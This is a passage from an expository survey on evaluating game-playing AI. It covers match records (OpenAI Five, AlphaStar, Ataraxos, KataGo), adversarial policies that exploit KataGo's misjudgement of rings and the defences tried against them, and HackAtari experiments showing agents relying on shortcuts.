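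Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, concluded that nobody had found an easy exploit like those that work against hand-programmed bots. The results support this. The winning players had an average rating of 6,500, far above most of the public, so winning apparently took skill as well as a good idea. OpenAI Five also clearly did better than the 2017 bot, which lost to several distinct tactics in just over 1,000 games. But Arena lasted four days, and each team played an average of 2.3 games. Very few teams came near the 50 games that N0tail had in mind.

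### Human teammates

Some evidence for OpenAI Five's generality came from games with human teammates, which it hadn't trained for. In training, copies of its network controlled all five heroes on a team. OpenAI found that, without further training, the agent could also play with people controlling some of the heroes. The developers had considered such a match for The International in 2018 but had assumed that the agent would need special preparation. They were surprised at how well the mixed teams worked.

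Playing with human teammates departs from the training setting, because a human moves differently from a copy of the agent and makes mistakes that a copy would not make. Varied training may help explain why the agent could cope with this. Berner and colleagues randomised the heroes and their items in the training games, among other things, and played 20% of the games against older versions of the agent. But these measures varied the situation and the opponents, so they do not fully explain why the agent could cope with unfamiliar teammates.

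More than 18,000 people took part in Arena's cooperative mode. OpenAI reports that its testers felt supported by their teammates and enjoyed the games, which suggests that the agent remained useful, but these impressions don't measure skill. A better test would compare a team's win rate with OpenAI Five in three positions to its win rate with three strong humans in those positions. The heroes, items and aim of the game also stayed the same, so the result supports generality across teammates but not across tasks.

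### AlphaStar

StarCraft II is a strategy game in which each player gathers resources, builds an army and commands it in real time, using one of three races with different units. DeepMind's program AlphaStar won its first ten games against professionals in December 2018, beating TLO 5–0 and then the stronger MaNa 5–0.

The matches took place behind closed doors on a single map, with both sides playing the Protoss race, which TLO did not normally play. Each game was against a different agent from the league, so neither human player could learn an agent's habits in one game and exploit them in the next. Ten wins by ten agents are good evidence that the league produced strong agents, but very little evidence of how any one agent would do in a rematch.

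The agents in these matches could take in every visible part of the map at once, whereas a human has to move a camera. In January 2019 MaNa played a live game against a new agent that also had to control a camera, and won. MaNa kept sending a small force into the agent's base, and the agent kept bringing its army back to defend. The camera's effect on the result is unclear because this agent had trained for only about a week and MaNa had had time to think about the earlier defeats.

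Critics also disputed DeepMind's account of AlphaStar's speed. DeepMind reported that the agent averaged about 280 actions per minute, fewer than either professional. Critics replied that this average was misleading, since AlphaStar could exceed 1,000 in the middle of a fight and nearly all of its actions had an effect, while many of a human's clicks are redundant. Irpan noted that AlphaStar's successful strategy with one unit, the Stalker, seemed to need very precise control. If the critics were right, part of AlphaStar's advantage came from execution that no human could match, so the score overstated its strategic skill.

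DeepMind limited the version of AlphaStar it described in *Nature* in 2019 to 22 distinct actions in any five seconds, made it view the game through a camera, and trained it to play all three races on the usual set of competitive maps. On the public server it reached Grandmaster, the top league, with each race, and ranked above 99.8% of active players. This result covers more of the game but is weaker evidence of superhuman skill, because the best professionals are also in the top 0.2%. AlphaStar played under anonymous accounts, so its opponents played normally but couldn't prepare for it.

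OpenAI faced the same question about fairness. Raising OpenAI Five's reaction time from 80 to 200 milliseconds, closer to the typical human time of about 250, made no visible difference to its play, and OpenAI attributed the agent's strength to teamwork. But the agent also received all the visible information at every step, while human players have to click on different parts of the map to see it.

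### Ataraxos and the Generals.io agent

Two more recent matches gave people a better chance to learn. Ataraxos, the Stratego program described earlier, played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion who has spent more than 600 weeks ranked first. It won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. The match took place before August 2025, and *Nature* published the result in 2026.

Sokota and colleagues designed the match to give Niemeijer a chance to find weaknesses. They spread the games over three weeks so that he could rest and prepare, and explained in advance that Ataraxos would not adapt. They paid him $1,000, plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. According to Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion, playing an opponent who could adapt was a large handicap for the program.

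Ataraxos won 15 of the 16 games that were not draws. If the two players were equal, Ataraxos would do at least this well with probability (1 + 16)/2^16, or about 0.00026. Sokota and colleagues warn that this calculation treats the games as independent, which they were not, because Niemeijer was changing strategy during the match. This makes the result more impressive, since adapting could only be expected to help the human. Visitors to the 2025 world championship later played 40 games against Ataraxos and won 2.

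The longest record against a single person comes from Generals.io, an online strategy game in which players expand across a grid and try to capture the opponent's base, seeing only the area around their own territory. The agent won 189 of 256 games against Mithraaaa, whom the community regards as the best player of all time. Straka and colleagues used the same frozen network throughout, and the site records every game publicly, so opponents could study replays.

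Over two months, the agent won 82% of its rated games against humans. It won 88% against players rated below 80 and 70% against those rated 100 or more, so the same agent would have had a different overall win rate against a different mix of opponents. The claim that it is superhuman does not require a very high win rate, since even much weaker players sometimes win, partly because so much of the map is hidden.

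Straka and colleagues also recalculated the ratings of all 14,616 players in six ways. In five of them, the chance that any other regular player was as strong as the agent was below 5%. In the sixth, which mostly reflects a player's last ten games, it was 11%, another sign that ten games can establish little. The most informative comparison in the head-to-head series would be between Mithraaaa's win rates in the earlier and later games. A steady rate would suggest that 256 games of practice had not revealed a reliable exploit.

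Both programs played under almost normal conditions. Ataraxos played classic Stratego, and the Generals.io agent used the public server's own maps and pace, though only in one-on-one games. A turn in Generals.io lasts half a second, which probably favours a program that can process the whole visible board every turn.

### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

The conditions of Shin Jin-seo's match against KataGo favoured Shin. The organisers gave him two handicap stones and far more time, and 羊城晚报 reports that they also stopped KataGo from calculating while he was thinking.

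Shin resigned the opening game after 245 moves (이, 2026, *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽*). KataGo had played an unexpected move early on (천, 2026, *신진서, 카타고에 최종국 완승…역전극으로 '인간 희망' 쐈다*). In the second game, Shin chose a long, complicated opening sequence that settles a large part of the board quickly, leaving KataGo less room to catch up. Shin won by 4.5 points after nearly five hours, despite thinking at one stage that the game was lost. *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026) describes this as the first official win by any professional over KataGo, even with two stones.

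The deciding game was calmer. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), relaying the South Korean news agency Yonhap, says Shin had planned to avoid fights and hold secure territory. Shin attacked at move 80, turned the resulting position into territory, and won by 11.5 points.

These tactics are ordinary good play for someone with a head start. They are almost the opposite of the adversary's strategy, which depends on capturing one huge group. Shin's win is therefore not another exploit, and it doesn't show that the weakness behind the adversary's wins has gone away.

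The margins suggest that KataGo still played better. Shin started the final game with a lead worth 18.5 points, according to the Yonhap report. KataGo reduced that lead by 7 points in the final game and, if the starting lead was the same, by 14 in the previous one. Final margins are only a rough guide, because a Go program normally tries to win, not to reduce the size of a loss. But they fit the view that Shin won by losing his lead slowly enough to finish ahead.

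Three games are also too few to estimate Shin's chances reliably. A player with a 14% chance of winning each game would still win at least two of three games in about one match in 20. Professionals had previously done badly against KataGo with two stones, so Shin's true chance of winning a game may well be below half. But Shin changed approach after the first defeat and won twice, and N0tail had predicted the same kind of improvement for OG.

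### Time to study the agent

The table below shows the upper limit that each record places on an agent's loss rate, and how much practice the opponents had. The limits are at the 95% level and assume that opponents did not learn. If a record combines several opponents, its limit applies only to that mix of opponents.

| Agent and opponents | Wins–losses | Highest compatible loss rate | Games per opponent against the same agent |
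|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 Dota bot, Arteezy | 10–0 | 26% | 10 |
| AlphaStar, TLO and MaNa (2018) | 10–0 | 26% | 1 |
| OpenAI Five, four professional teams | 8–0 | 31% | 2 |
| OpenAI Five, Arena | 7,215–42 | 0.75% | 2.3 on average |
| Ataraxos, Niemeijer | 15–1, with 4 draws | 22% | 20 |
| Generals.io agent, Mithraaaa | 189–67 | 32% | 256 |

Arena has by far the lowest limit, but its teams had hardly any practice. The Generals.io series has the highest limit because Mithraaaa won a quarter of the games. It is still better evidence that a strong player can't quickly learn to beat the agent, because a large number of games can't replace a long series against the same person.

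OpenAI and DeepMind decided which heroes, maps and races to include, and they chose ones that their agents could play. When the audience chose OpenAI Five's heroes in August 2018, its estimated chance of winning fell to 2.9%. It is reasonable for a developer to start with a reduced game, but a win there is evidence only about the reduced game. To find out whether the result extends to the full game, the developer has to add the missing parts, and the attempt to train OpenAI Five on 25 heroes suggests that this can be slow.

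Opponents also need a reason to play strangely. A professional in a single televised match will usually rely on familiar strategies, because a failed experiment loses a game. The visitors in 2017 had nothing at stake and were allowed to try anything, and they found tactics that most of the professionals had not. Niemeijer had 20 games, which left room for some experiments, and was paid for each win. Ladder players who don't know that their opponent is a program have no reason to experiment, so AlphaStar's anonymous games tested ordinary play well but were a poor way to find exploits.

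Within these limits, match records are good evidence that a program has broad skill at its game. The programs in the table could not have beaten some of the strongest players in the world, who were trying to win, without it. But even Mithraaaa had to look for weaknesses by hand, one game at a time.

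## Searching for exploits in superhuman Go programs

A person looking for weaknesses in a Go program can try only a few ideas a day. Wang and colleagues used a second program to search for them by playing about a million games against KataGo. People had used KataGo as a sparring partner and analysis tool since 2019, but as far as the team knows, nobody had exploited the weaknesses the search found.

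### How the adversary trains

During a game, the adversary can only place a stone or pass, like any other player. Its advantage comes from training, when the team could run KataGo's network on any position as often as it liked but did not use the network's parameters. Anyone who can run a copy of a Go program has this kind of access.

The training follows AlphaZero's loop, except that the learner plays against a frozen KataGo instead of a copy of itself. The adversary learns only from its own moves, because a network that also learned from KataGo's moves would imitate KataGo. The adversary starts with random parameters, which encourages exploration. Tseng and colleagues later tried starting an adversary from KataGo's own network, and its win rate stayed flat for 50 million training steps.

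The adversary's search also differs from AlphaZero's, which treats the opponent as evaluating moves the way AlphaZero does. That makes sense in self-play, but an adversary that searched this way would overlook any trap that works only on KataGo. When it is KataGo's turn in the adversary's search, the adversary instead runs KataGo's network and samples a move from the network's probabilities. This models KataGo perfectly when KataGo plays without search, but underestimates KataGo's strength otherwise. The team also built a version that runs KataGo's whole search at each of these positions. This version predicts KataGo's moves better, but it multiplies the computation by KataGo's number of visits, so the main training runs used the first version.

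A network with random parameters would lose almost every game against the full KataGo. The team therefore used a curriculum, starting with early, weak KataGo networks and switching to a stronger one whenever the adversary won more than half its games. Once the adversary could beat the newest network without search, the team raised KataGo's search in steps, up to 131,072 visits per move. For most of these steps, the team required the adversary to win 75% of its games first.

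### The pass attack

The first weakness found was in how KataGo ends games. Under the Tromp-Taylor rules, which are standard in computer Go, players do not remove dead stones before scoring. An empty area counts for a player only if it touches no enemy stones. The adversary secures one corner and scatters dead stones across the rest of the board, which KataGo controls. KataGo passes, the adversary passes, and the game ends. The adversary scores its corner, while KataGo gets nothing for the large areas that still contain enemy stones.

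This attack won 99.9% of games against KataGo when KataGo played without search. Training the attack took 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times and won the three games in which it didn't pass. After KataGo's last move, its network predicted on average that it would win by about 135 points, when it was one move from losing by 86.

Human players would have agreed that the scattered stones were dead, which would have given KataGo the win. Some people therefore suspected that KataGo was following human custom. Wang and colleagues reply that they had switched off KataGo's optional settings for human-style play, and that it had trained on these rules at least as often as on any others. The pass was therefore a real mistake under the rules in force, but it was a mistake about a scoring convention and is weak evidence about KataGo's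 judgement of which stones are alive.

The attack also fails once KataGo searches enough. With 8 visits per move, KataGo lost 15% of games to the adversary, or 88% when the adversary used the more accurate search. With 32 visits, it was safe from both versions. Without search, KataGo had other weaknesses of this kind. For example, a script that placed stones at random around the edge of the board won 45% of its games as White.

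The team then added a rule that stops KataGo from passing while it has a legal move outside territory that is permanently its own. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against this patched version, which was almost as strong as before in ordinary play. But the rule sometimes forced KataGo to move when it should have passed, as in a position called seki, where whoever moves first in a shared area loses stones there. Another adversary learned to set up seki positions and beat the patched version, though it lost to the original version.

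### The cyclic attack

The team repeated the procedure against the patched KataGo, which produced the adversary described in the opening section. It leads KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. It won all 1,048 games against the patched version playing without search, and 97.3% of its games against the ordinary version at 4,096 visits. At a million visits it won 82% of 50 games, and at ten million, 72% of 50. With so few games, the true rate at ten million visits could be from about 58% to 83%. But at that setting KataGo needs over an hour per move on a good home computer, while the adversary used only 600 visits.

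The adversary's network has 6 blocks of layers, compared with KataGo's 40. Wang and colleagues estimate that training the adversary took 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. Tseng and colleagues estimate 10%, because their estimate of the computation used to train KataGo is higher.

Wang and colleagues annotate one typical game, in which KataGo plays Black with 1,600 visits per move. The adversary's opening moves are so poor that KataGo's estimated chance of winning is above 90% before move 10, and a strong human in KataGo's place would also expect to win. At move 20, in one quarter of the board, the adversary starts a small group that any experienced player would consider dead. Elsewhere it plays mostly on the second and third lines from the edge, so KataGo gains control of the centre.

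KataGo surrounds the small white group with stones that join into a ring. From move 74, the adversary gradually builds a wall of white stones around the ring. This takes more than 100 moves, during which KataGo could rescue the ring with simple moves that even someone who had played for a few months might find. At move 189 the adversary closes the ring's last way out. The game continues for another 109 moves, but KataGo can no longer recover.

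In games like this, KataGo's network typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, and often until the move before. The adversary's estimate changes much more gradually.

The adversary developed this strategy gradually. Its early wins came from assorted tactics in which an expert could find no pattern. Later it learned to capture large groups, only some of them rings, by surrounding them with many small threats. It settled on capturing rings about halfway through training, and it struggled against KataGo with search until close to the end.

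More search helps KataGo. The team's Go expert picked ten positions from games that KataGo had lost to an earlier version of the adversary, each at KataGo's last chance to win. KataGo had chosen a losing move in all ten with 1,600 visits, but found a winning move in eight with 500,000. But when the adversary trained against deeper search, it learned to induce the decisive mistake earlier, an average of 8.4 moves before the capture instead of 6.4. In five positions from games at a million visits, KataGo still chose a losing move after a billion visits.

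### Why KataGo misjudges rings

David Wu, KataGo's creator, has proposed an explanation. KataGo's network is convolutional, so each layer updates a point on the board using only that point and its immediate neighbours, and information moves across the board one step per layer. To judge whether a large group is in danger, the network needs something like a count of the group's liberties, but no part of the network has information about the whole group until many layers have passed.

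In a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an essay from February 2023, Wu sketched a method for counting liberties that such a network might learn. Each stone passes its neighbour a count of the liberties behind it, plus any of its own. This gives the right total for a chain of stones, even one with branches. In a ring, however, the count returns to where it started and continues, so the same liberties are added again. If the count went round a ring with four liberties three times, the result would be 12, and a group close to capture would look safe.

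The correct method has to track which points it has already counted, which uses more of the network's capacity and earns little reward in training. Wu guessed that large rings whose safety is in doubt come up in fewer than 0.1% of natural games, and in professional play they appear only every few years. The adversary tries to create one in every game. This makes such games over 1,000 times as common as in training, so by the bound given earlier, a low average error in training is almost no evidence of how well KataGo judges rings.

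There is good evidence that the ring itself matters. Wu found that editing a position to break the ring removes KataGo's misjudgement, even when the group inside remains surrounded. Wang and colleagues made pairs of positions that differ by one stone but have the same best moves and the same groups alive. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently. The clearest internal differences appeared in two or three of the 256 channels in layer 26 of the network. Later training on ring positions changed the same channels, though this doesn't reveal what they compute.

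The exact mechanism is less certain. The essay argues that miscounting can't be the full explanation, because KataGo solves simpler problems in which a surrounded group and its attackers share liberties. Wu replied that the theory predicts KataGo will solve problems without a ring and fail on those with one. Wu was more than 70% confident that local processing and a lack of examples were the main reasons, even if the theory's details about counting turned out to be wrong.

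### Other programs and human attackers

If the weakness comes from a training method that many programs share, other programs should have it too. Wang and colleagues tested the adversary, without retraining it, on Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo at settings where both play above human level. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, even though its search still predicted KataGo's moves rather than its opponent's.

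These win rates are low, but a beginner would normally have no chance. A member of the team pointed out in the comments on the essay that a player who won 3.5% of games against the world's top-ranked human would rank in the top 250. Wu also tested Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo on positions by hand, and all three badly misjudged rings. Wu thought the win rates differed mostly because the adversary had trained specifically against KataGo.

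Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert and a strong amateur, studied the adversary's games and then used its strategy without computer help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot on the KGS Go server at the time, a customised KataGo that the team had not helped build. Pelrine also beat it after giving it three, five and nine handicap stones. A human professional given nine stones would be virtually certain to beat any opponent. Pelrine beat KataGo and Leela Zero too, with both set to 100,000 visits per move. Other players have since used the attack against several more programs, including the Chinese program FineArt.

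Pelrine's wins show that the weakness covers a broad family of positions. The adversary might have been relying on subtle patterns of stones that happened to upset one particular network, but Pelrine had no access to the opponent's calculations and could not have memorised enough sequences to win so often. A person can learn to produce these positions from a short description. The player builds a small group inside the program's territory, lets the program surround it, and loosely surrounds the surrounding stones, while keeping the score on the rest of the board close enough for the capture to decide the game.

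Timbers and colleagues used a similar method, approximate best response, to attack a replica of AlphaZero. Wang and colleagues report that the attack won 90% of games when the replica played without search and 65% when it used 800 visits. The replica never played against humans, so Wang and colleagues used indirect comparisons to estimate its strength. With 800 visits, they placed it somewhere between the world's top 300 players and slightly above the best human. The attack supports the view that KataGo is not a special case, but the KataGo result shows more clearly that a superhuman program can fail.

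### One rating scale for three players

Solving the Elo formula given earlier for the rating difference D that corresponds to a win rate w gives

D = 400 · log₁₀[w / (1 − w)]

A 97.3% win rate corresponds to a rating difference, D, of about 623. Tseng and colleagues estimate that this version of KataGo has a rating of roughly 5,120 with 4,096 visits, so the adversary's rating would be about 5,750. The best human, rated 3,845, should beat the adversary about once in 57,000 games. But a novice on Wang's team beat it as both Black and White.

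No change to the numbers can fix this. Let A, K and H be the ratings of the adversary, KataGo and a human amateur. The results require A − K, K − H and H − A all to be positive. But whatever the three ratings are,

(A − K) + (K − H) + (H − A) = 0

and three positive numbers cannot add up to zero. More games would only make the contradiction clearer.

A rating system will still produce a rating for each player, but the rating will depend on which opponents that player has faced. If KataGo's record included thousands of games against the adversary, its rating would fall, even though the program would be the same. KataGo's very high ratings come mostly from games against other versions of itself and similar programs, none of which played to make it build rings.

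### Three attempts at a defence

Go should be a favourable setting for building a robust program, because the rules are fixed, an attacker can only make legal moves, and the cyclic attack is easy to explain to a beginner. Tseng and colleagues tested three defences and trained new adversaries against each defended program, because a defence that stops only the old attack may be of little use.

KataGo's developers had started the first defence in December 2022. Wu spent several hours choosing and editing ring positions, and about 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games then began from them, a share that later grew to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023 the original adversary lost all 400 games against KataGo at 1,600 visits. But Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games against the same network at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

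Tseng and colleagues trained one adversary that won 65% of games at 4,096 visits against KataGo's December 2023 network, and another that beat it without using rings. Wu added positions from both to KataGo's training in February 2024. These two attacks had almost stopped working against the May 2024 network, but a third adversary built longer, larger rings and won 75% of games against it at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536.

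The attack without rings, which Tseng and colleagues call the gift attack, relies on the superko rule. This rule forbids any move that would recreate an earlier position of the whole board. KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones and then needs to take one back. Superko makes the recapture illegal, so the adversary's dead group comes back to life. The mistake is strange because KataGo trained with this rule, and one of its network's inputs marks the moves the rule forbids. The sacrifice would gain nothing even if the recapture were legal, and a human could simply keep the two stones connected.

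For the second defence, the team trained KataGo and the adversary in turn for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, and then the adversary trained against the improved KataGo. At moderate levels of search, the final KataGo lost only a few percent of its games against the adversaries it had trained against. But the ninth adversary, which it had not trained against, won 59% of games at 4,096 visits. All nine adversaries built rings, which varied in size, location and the shape of the group inside. A person who knew how to stop one of these attacks could almost certainly stop them all.

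The team also trained adversaries that had never played the intermediate versions. One, called the atari adversary, leaves many of its own stones in atari, where KataGo could capture them on the next move. Capturing one of them would save KataGo's ring, but KataGo instead protects a connection between two parts of the ring and loses all of it. This adversary won 81% of games at 512 visits.

The third defence replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can combine information from distant parts of the board within a single layer. The new program learned entirely from its own games. It won two of three games against professionals, and the team estimates that it is slightly stronger than the best human at 65,536 visits. At that setting, it lost 78% of games to a retrained cyclic adversary. At 512 visits, it also lost 2.5% of games to the original adversary, which had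 never trained against it.

This result counts against the part of Wu's theory that attributes the error to convolutions. On an 11-by-11 board, the team constructed a ring position that Black is winning, but the transformer program gave White a 79.9% chance of winning. When the team swapped one stone to break the ring, the program gave White a 1.7% chance. The shortage of rings in self-play remains a plausible cause, as does some wider tendency of neural networks to learn the simpler count. Tseng and colleagues do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better.

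The last column of the table compares the compute used to train the adversary, including any earlier adversary it started from, with the compute used to train its victim.

| Program | Attack | Adversary's win rate (victim's visits) | Training cost relative to victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022, no defence | Original cyclic | 97% (4,096); 72% (10 million) | 10% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 47% (4,096) | 13% |
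| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 91% (512) | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 65% (4,096); 27% (65,536) | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger cyclic | 75% (4,096); 56% (65,536) | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ninth-round cyclic | 59% (4,096); 42% (65,536) | 26% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Atari | 81% (512); 4% (4,096) | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained cyclic | 78% (65,536) | 467% |

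The transformer's figure is so high because its training was short. Retraining the adversary took less computation than training the transformer, but this comparison is less damning than those with KataGo, which had far more training.

### Evidence in favour of the defence

Defenders can, however, stop an unchanging attack quickly and with few resources, a point also made on the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. After Wu added the new positions in early 2024, the gift adversary's win rate at 512 visits fell from 91% to zero wins in 200 games. The same update cut the cyclic adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits from 65% to 3%. Over the nine rounds of attack and defence, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training the defenders.

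Defences can also increase the compute needed for new attacks. Wang and colleagues needed about 1,150 GPU-days (days of work by one V100 graphics chip) to raise their adversary's win rate to 47% against the May 2023 network. They roughly estimated that a win rate above 90% would take around 10,000 GPU-days, over four times the compute used for the original adversary. But the compute needed has not risen steadily. A year later, an adversary that started from the one with the 47% win rate needed only 293 more GPU-days to win most of its games against a network with nearly five times as much training on ring positions.

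Some attacks stop working when the program searches more. The atari adversary's win rate fell from 81% at 512 visits to 4% at 4,096, and another adversary's fell from 91% to 5%. The gift attack weakens quickly above about 1,000 visits. Tseng and colleagues suggest that it works only if KataGo searches the area enough to find the sacrifice attractive but not enough to see what happens next. In a cyclic attack, the decisive mistake can come many moves before the capture, so extra search is less likely to reveal it.

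Pelrine's attempts to copy the new attacks fit this pattern. The gift attack worked only when KataGo had no real search, and failed at 256 and 512 visits. One of the cyclic attacks took over 20 attempts at 512 visits. But the attack with the larger ring worked on the third attempt against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits, and the transformer was the easiest to beat.

A program may still be exploitable when one adversary's training stalls, because the search for exploits may have started in the wrong place or ended too soon. The original adversary made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search. Nine rounds of training did not make KataGo safe at high visits, even though the atari adversary levelled off against it. The ninth-round adversary won 42% of games against the same program at 65,536 visits.

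Tseng and colleagues think a complete defence may still be possible with a much larger collection of attacks, which would require more efficient ways of finding them. They also suggest training methods that maintain many different opponents, and programs that keep learning while under attack, so that the attacker no longer faces a fixed opponent.

The newest KataGo network in these tests dates from May 2024. KataGo's developers began releasing larger and stronger networks that same month, but the team did not attack them because its software would have needed more work. The results therefore don't establish how well the networks of 2026 would resist such attacks.

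### Ke Jie on playing badly

In August 2026 Ke Jie, an eight-time world champion whom AlphaGo had once beaten easily, said on a livestream that humans can now beat the best Go programs by deliberately playing badly. *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (三言财经, 2026) reports his explanation that researchers had set very weak programs against strong ones, and that people had then found they could do the same. The human plays chaotic moves, the program follows along, and its position slowly collapses. Ke said this can work even when the program has a nine-stone head start.

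This closely matches the cyclic attack and Pelrine's handicap games. Ke also said clearly that such a win comes from a bug, not superior strength. A player of Ke's level believes the weakness still exists, a month after Shin Jin-seo needed two handicap stones to beat KataGo with ordinary play. But the article includes no game records and doesn't identify the programs or their settings, so it is weak evidence about any particular network from 2026.

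Ke also claimed that knowing about the bug would have guaranteed a win against AlphaGo. That is plausible, since AlphaGo's successors have the bug, but nobody has tested the claim on the version Ke played.

### Whether "superhuman" is the right word

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* argues that a program is not superhuman if strong human players can reliably beat it. An earlier version also described Go as no longer "solved", but the author changed the title after commenters objected that a game is solved only when the result of perfect play is known, and full-size Go has never been solved. The dispute about the meaning of "superhuman" was harder to settle.

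One commenter argued that a computer deserves the credit for the wins, because the humans were carrying out a strategy that a program had found using 7–14% as much compute as KataGo's training. The commenter compared this to finding a trick by querying a perfect simulation of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen millions of times, and doubted that someone who won that way would really have beaten Carlsen.

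The essay's author replied that chess players already prepare with computers, and nobody says that the computer won the game. Players can't memorise every line that might come up, so they have to understand and apply the ideas the computer gives them. The author accepted that a win would not count if two silly opening moves somehow made Carlsen start playing at random, but doubted that Carlsen has any weakness that a generally weak player could exploit the way the adversary exploits KataGo.

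This reply is convincing about Pelrine, who had to adapt the strategy to a new position in every game. It is less convincing as an argument that humans are better at Go, because people had played against KataGo for years before the adversary existed and had not discovered this way of winning.

Another objection was that the flaw might be unique to KataGo, so other programs could still be superhuman. The team replied with its results against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, and the commenter withdrew the objection. Wu's tests on other programs also led to the conclusion that the flaw was not unique to KataGo, though Wu did not take a position on the word "superhuman". Someone else asked whether Pelrine had beaten a weakened KataGo, since it used 100,000 visits rather than ten million. The answer was that KataGo's rating passes the best human's at around 128 visits.

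The two sides mostly agree about what happened but disagree about which opponents should count. KataGo is far above human level against people who play normal Go, and the best player in the world needs a handicap to beat it. But it can lose to an amateur who knows about rings, even with a nine-stone handicap in its favor. Calling it "superhuman" is therefore accurate only if one also states what its opponents know.

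Tseng and colleagues propose a stricter standard, which they call human robustness. A program is human-robust if an all-knowing observer could find no moment in a game when a person of ordinary skill, taking over from the program, would consistently and deliberately do much better. None of the defended programs passes, because an amateur who took over in time would capture the stones inside the ring and save the game. This test avoids the argument about who deserves credit for the exploit, since only the program's mistakes count. But it is so demanding that even a world champion who once overlooked a simple capture might fail it.

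## Experiments that change the game after training

The Go adversaries won under the usual rules by steering KataGo into positions that rarely came up in its self-play. Researchers can also change the game itself. They train an agent on one version, freeze its weights, and record its score on a version it was not trained on. Ideally, people who have practised the first version also try the second, which shows how much the change should lower a competent player's score.

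If a game is made harder after training, a lower score is ambiguous. When the enemies move twice as fast and an agent's score halves, the agent may have learned something brittle, or it may have coped as well as anyone could. Making the game easier removes this ambiguity. Someone who can cross a busy road can also cross it when the traffic has stopped. If an agent can cross the busy road but not the quiet one, difficulty can't be the reason, so its policy must have depended on the traffic in a way the task did not require. The agent has learned a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right action in training but is not what makes the action right.

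### Pong and the opponent's paddle

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) applies this design to games for the Atari 2600 console, the most widely used test for agents that learn from a screen. The games' source code is not public, so the team built HackAtari, which alters the console's memory while a game runs. It can freeze, recolour, move or remove objects, and offers more than 224 variations of over 33 games.

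In Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth until one side has 21 points, so the final margin lies between −21 and 21. The computer opponent moves its paddle up or down toward the ball, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's height, and agents learn to rely on it. Inspecting the network may not reveal this, because maps of the pixels that influence an agent's decisions highlight the ball and both paddles, as they would for an agent that followed the ball itself.

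One HackAtari variation keeps the opponent still while the ball travels towards the agent. The ball and the scoring work as before, and an opponent that moves less should be no harder to beat. But an agent trained with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, went from winning by 18 points to losing by 15. Four of the other five deep agents (neural networks that see only the screen) also went from winning to losing heavily. The fifth, IMPALA, which was trained on many copies of the game in parallel, still won, but by 6 points instead of 9.

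### HackAtari on fifteen games

For a comparison with people, Blüml and colleagues chose 15 games and one variation of each. They measured the change in a player's score as

[(S′ − R′) − (S − R)] / |S − R|

where S is the score on the original game, S′ the score on the variation, and R and R′ the scores of a program that presses buttons at random. A change of −100% means that the player has become no better than random. In Pong, random play scores about −20.6 on both versions, so PPO fell from 38.6 points above random to 5.6, a loss of 85%. IMPALA lost only 10%.

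IMPALA held up best among the deep agents, but it lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15 games. Human volunteers improved on 13 games but did slightly worse on Bank Heist and clearly worse on Ms. Pac-Man. The table gives average scores before and after the change for nine of the games.

| Game | Change | PPO | IMPALA | Volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Opponent still while the ball approaches the player | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
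| Freeway | All cars stopped | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Kangaroo | No monkeys or coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Frostbite | Ice floes lined up and still | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
| Breakout | Paddle and ball red | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| Boxing | Player's boxer red | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −3 → −1 |
| Space Invaders | Shields moved by three pixels | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
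| Star Gunner | Mountains removed | 29,288 → 15,781 | 166,881 → 171,169 | 2,436 → 2,937 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | Different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo climbs towards her joey, scoring points for reaching it, picking fruit and punching monkeys. When the monkeys and their coconuts are removed, nothing stands in her way, yet no deep agent averaged more than 81 points. Blüml and colleagues observe that the agents had learned to prioritize fighting over the rescue. That strategy had earned PPO more than four times an expert human's score in the original game, but it earned nothing without monkeys to punch.

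Other failures are harder to predict. Turning the paddle and ball red ruined PPO's performance in Breakout, but turning all the blocks red did not hurt it. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a road, PPO scored 8 with the cars stopped in one arrangement and 39 with them stopped at the edge of the screen. IMPALA showed the opposite pattern, scoring 35 and 11. Testing only one of these variations would have given a misleading ranking of the two agents.

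IMPALA's average over all 32 variations in the wider test, which covered 17 games, stayed above the level of expert human players despite heavy losses, because it started so far ahead. In Breakout it lost three-quarters of its score and still had 76 points, while professional game testers average about 30. In Star Gunner it did slightly better without the mountains. The count of ten bad losses also depends on the formula. When the formula is applied to the published scores, the count includes Bowling, where IMPALA's score rose from 45 to 62, because the score for random play rose by more than IMPALA's did.

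### The human comparison

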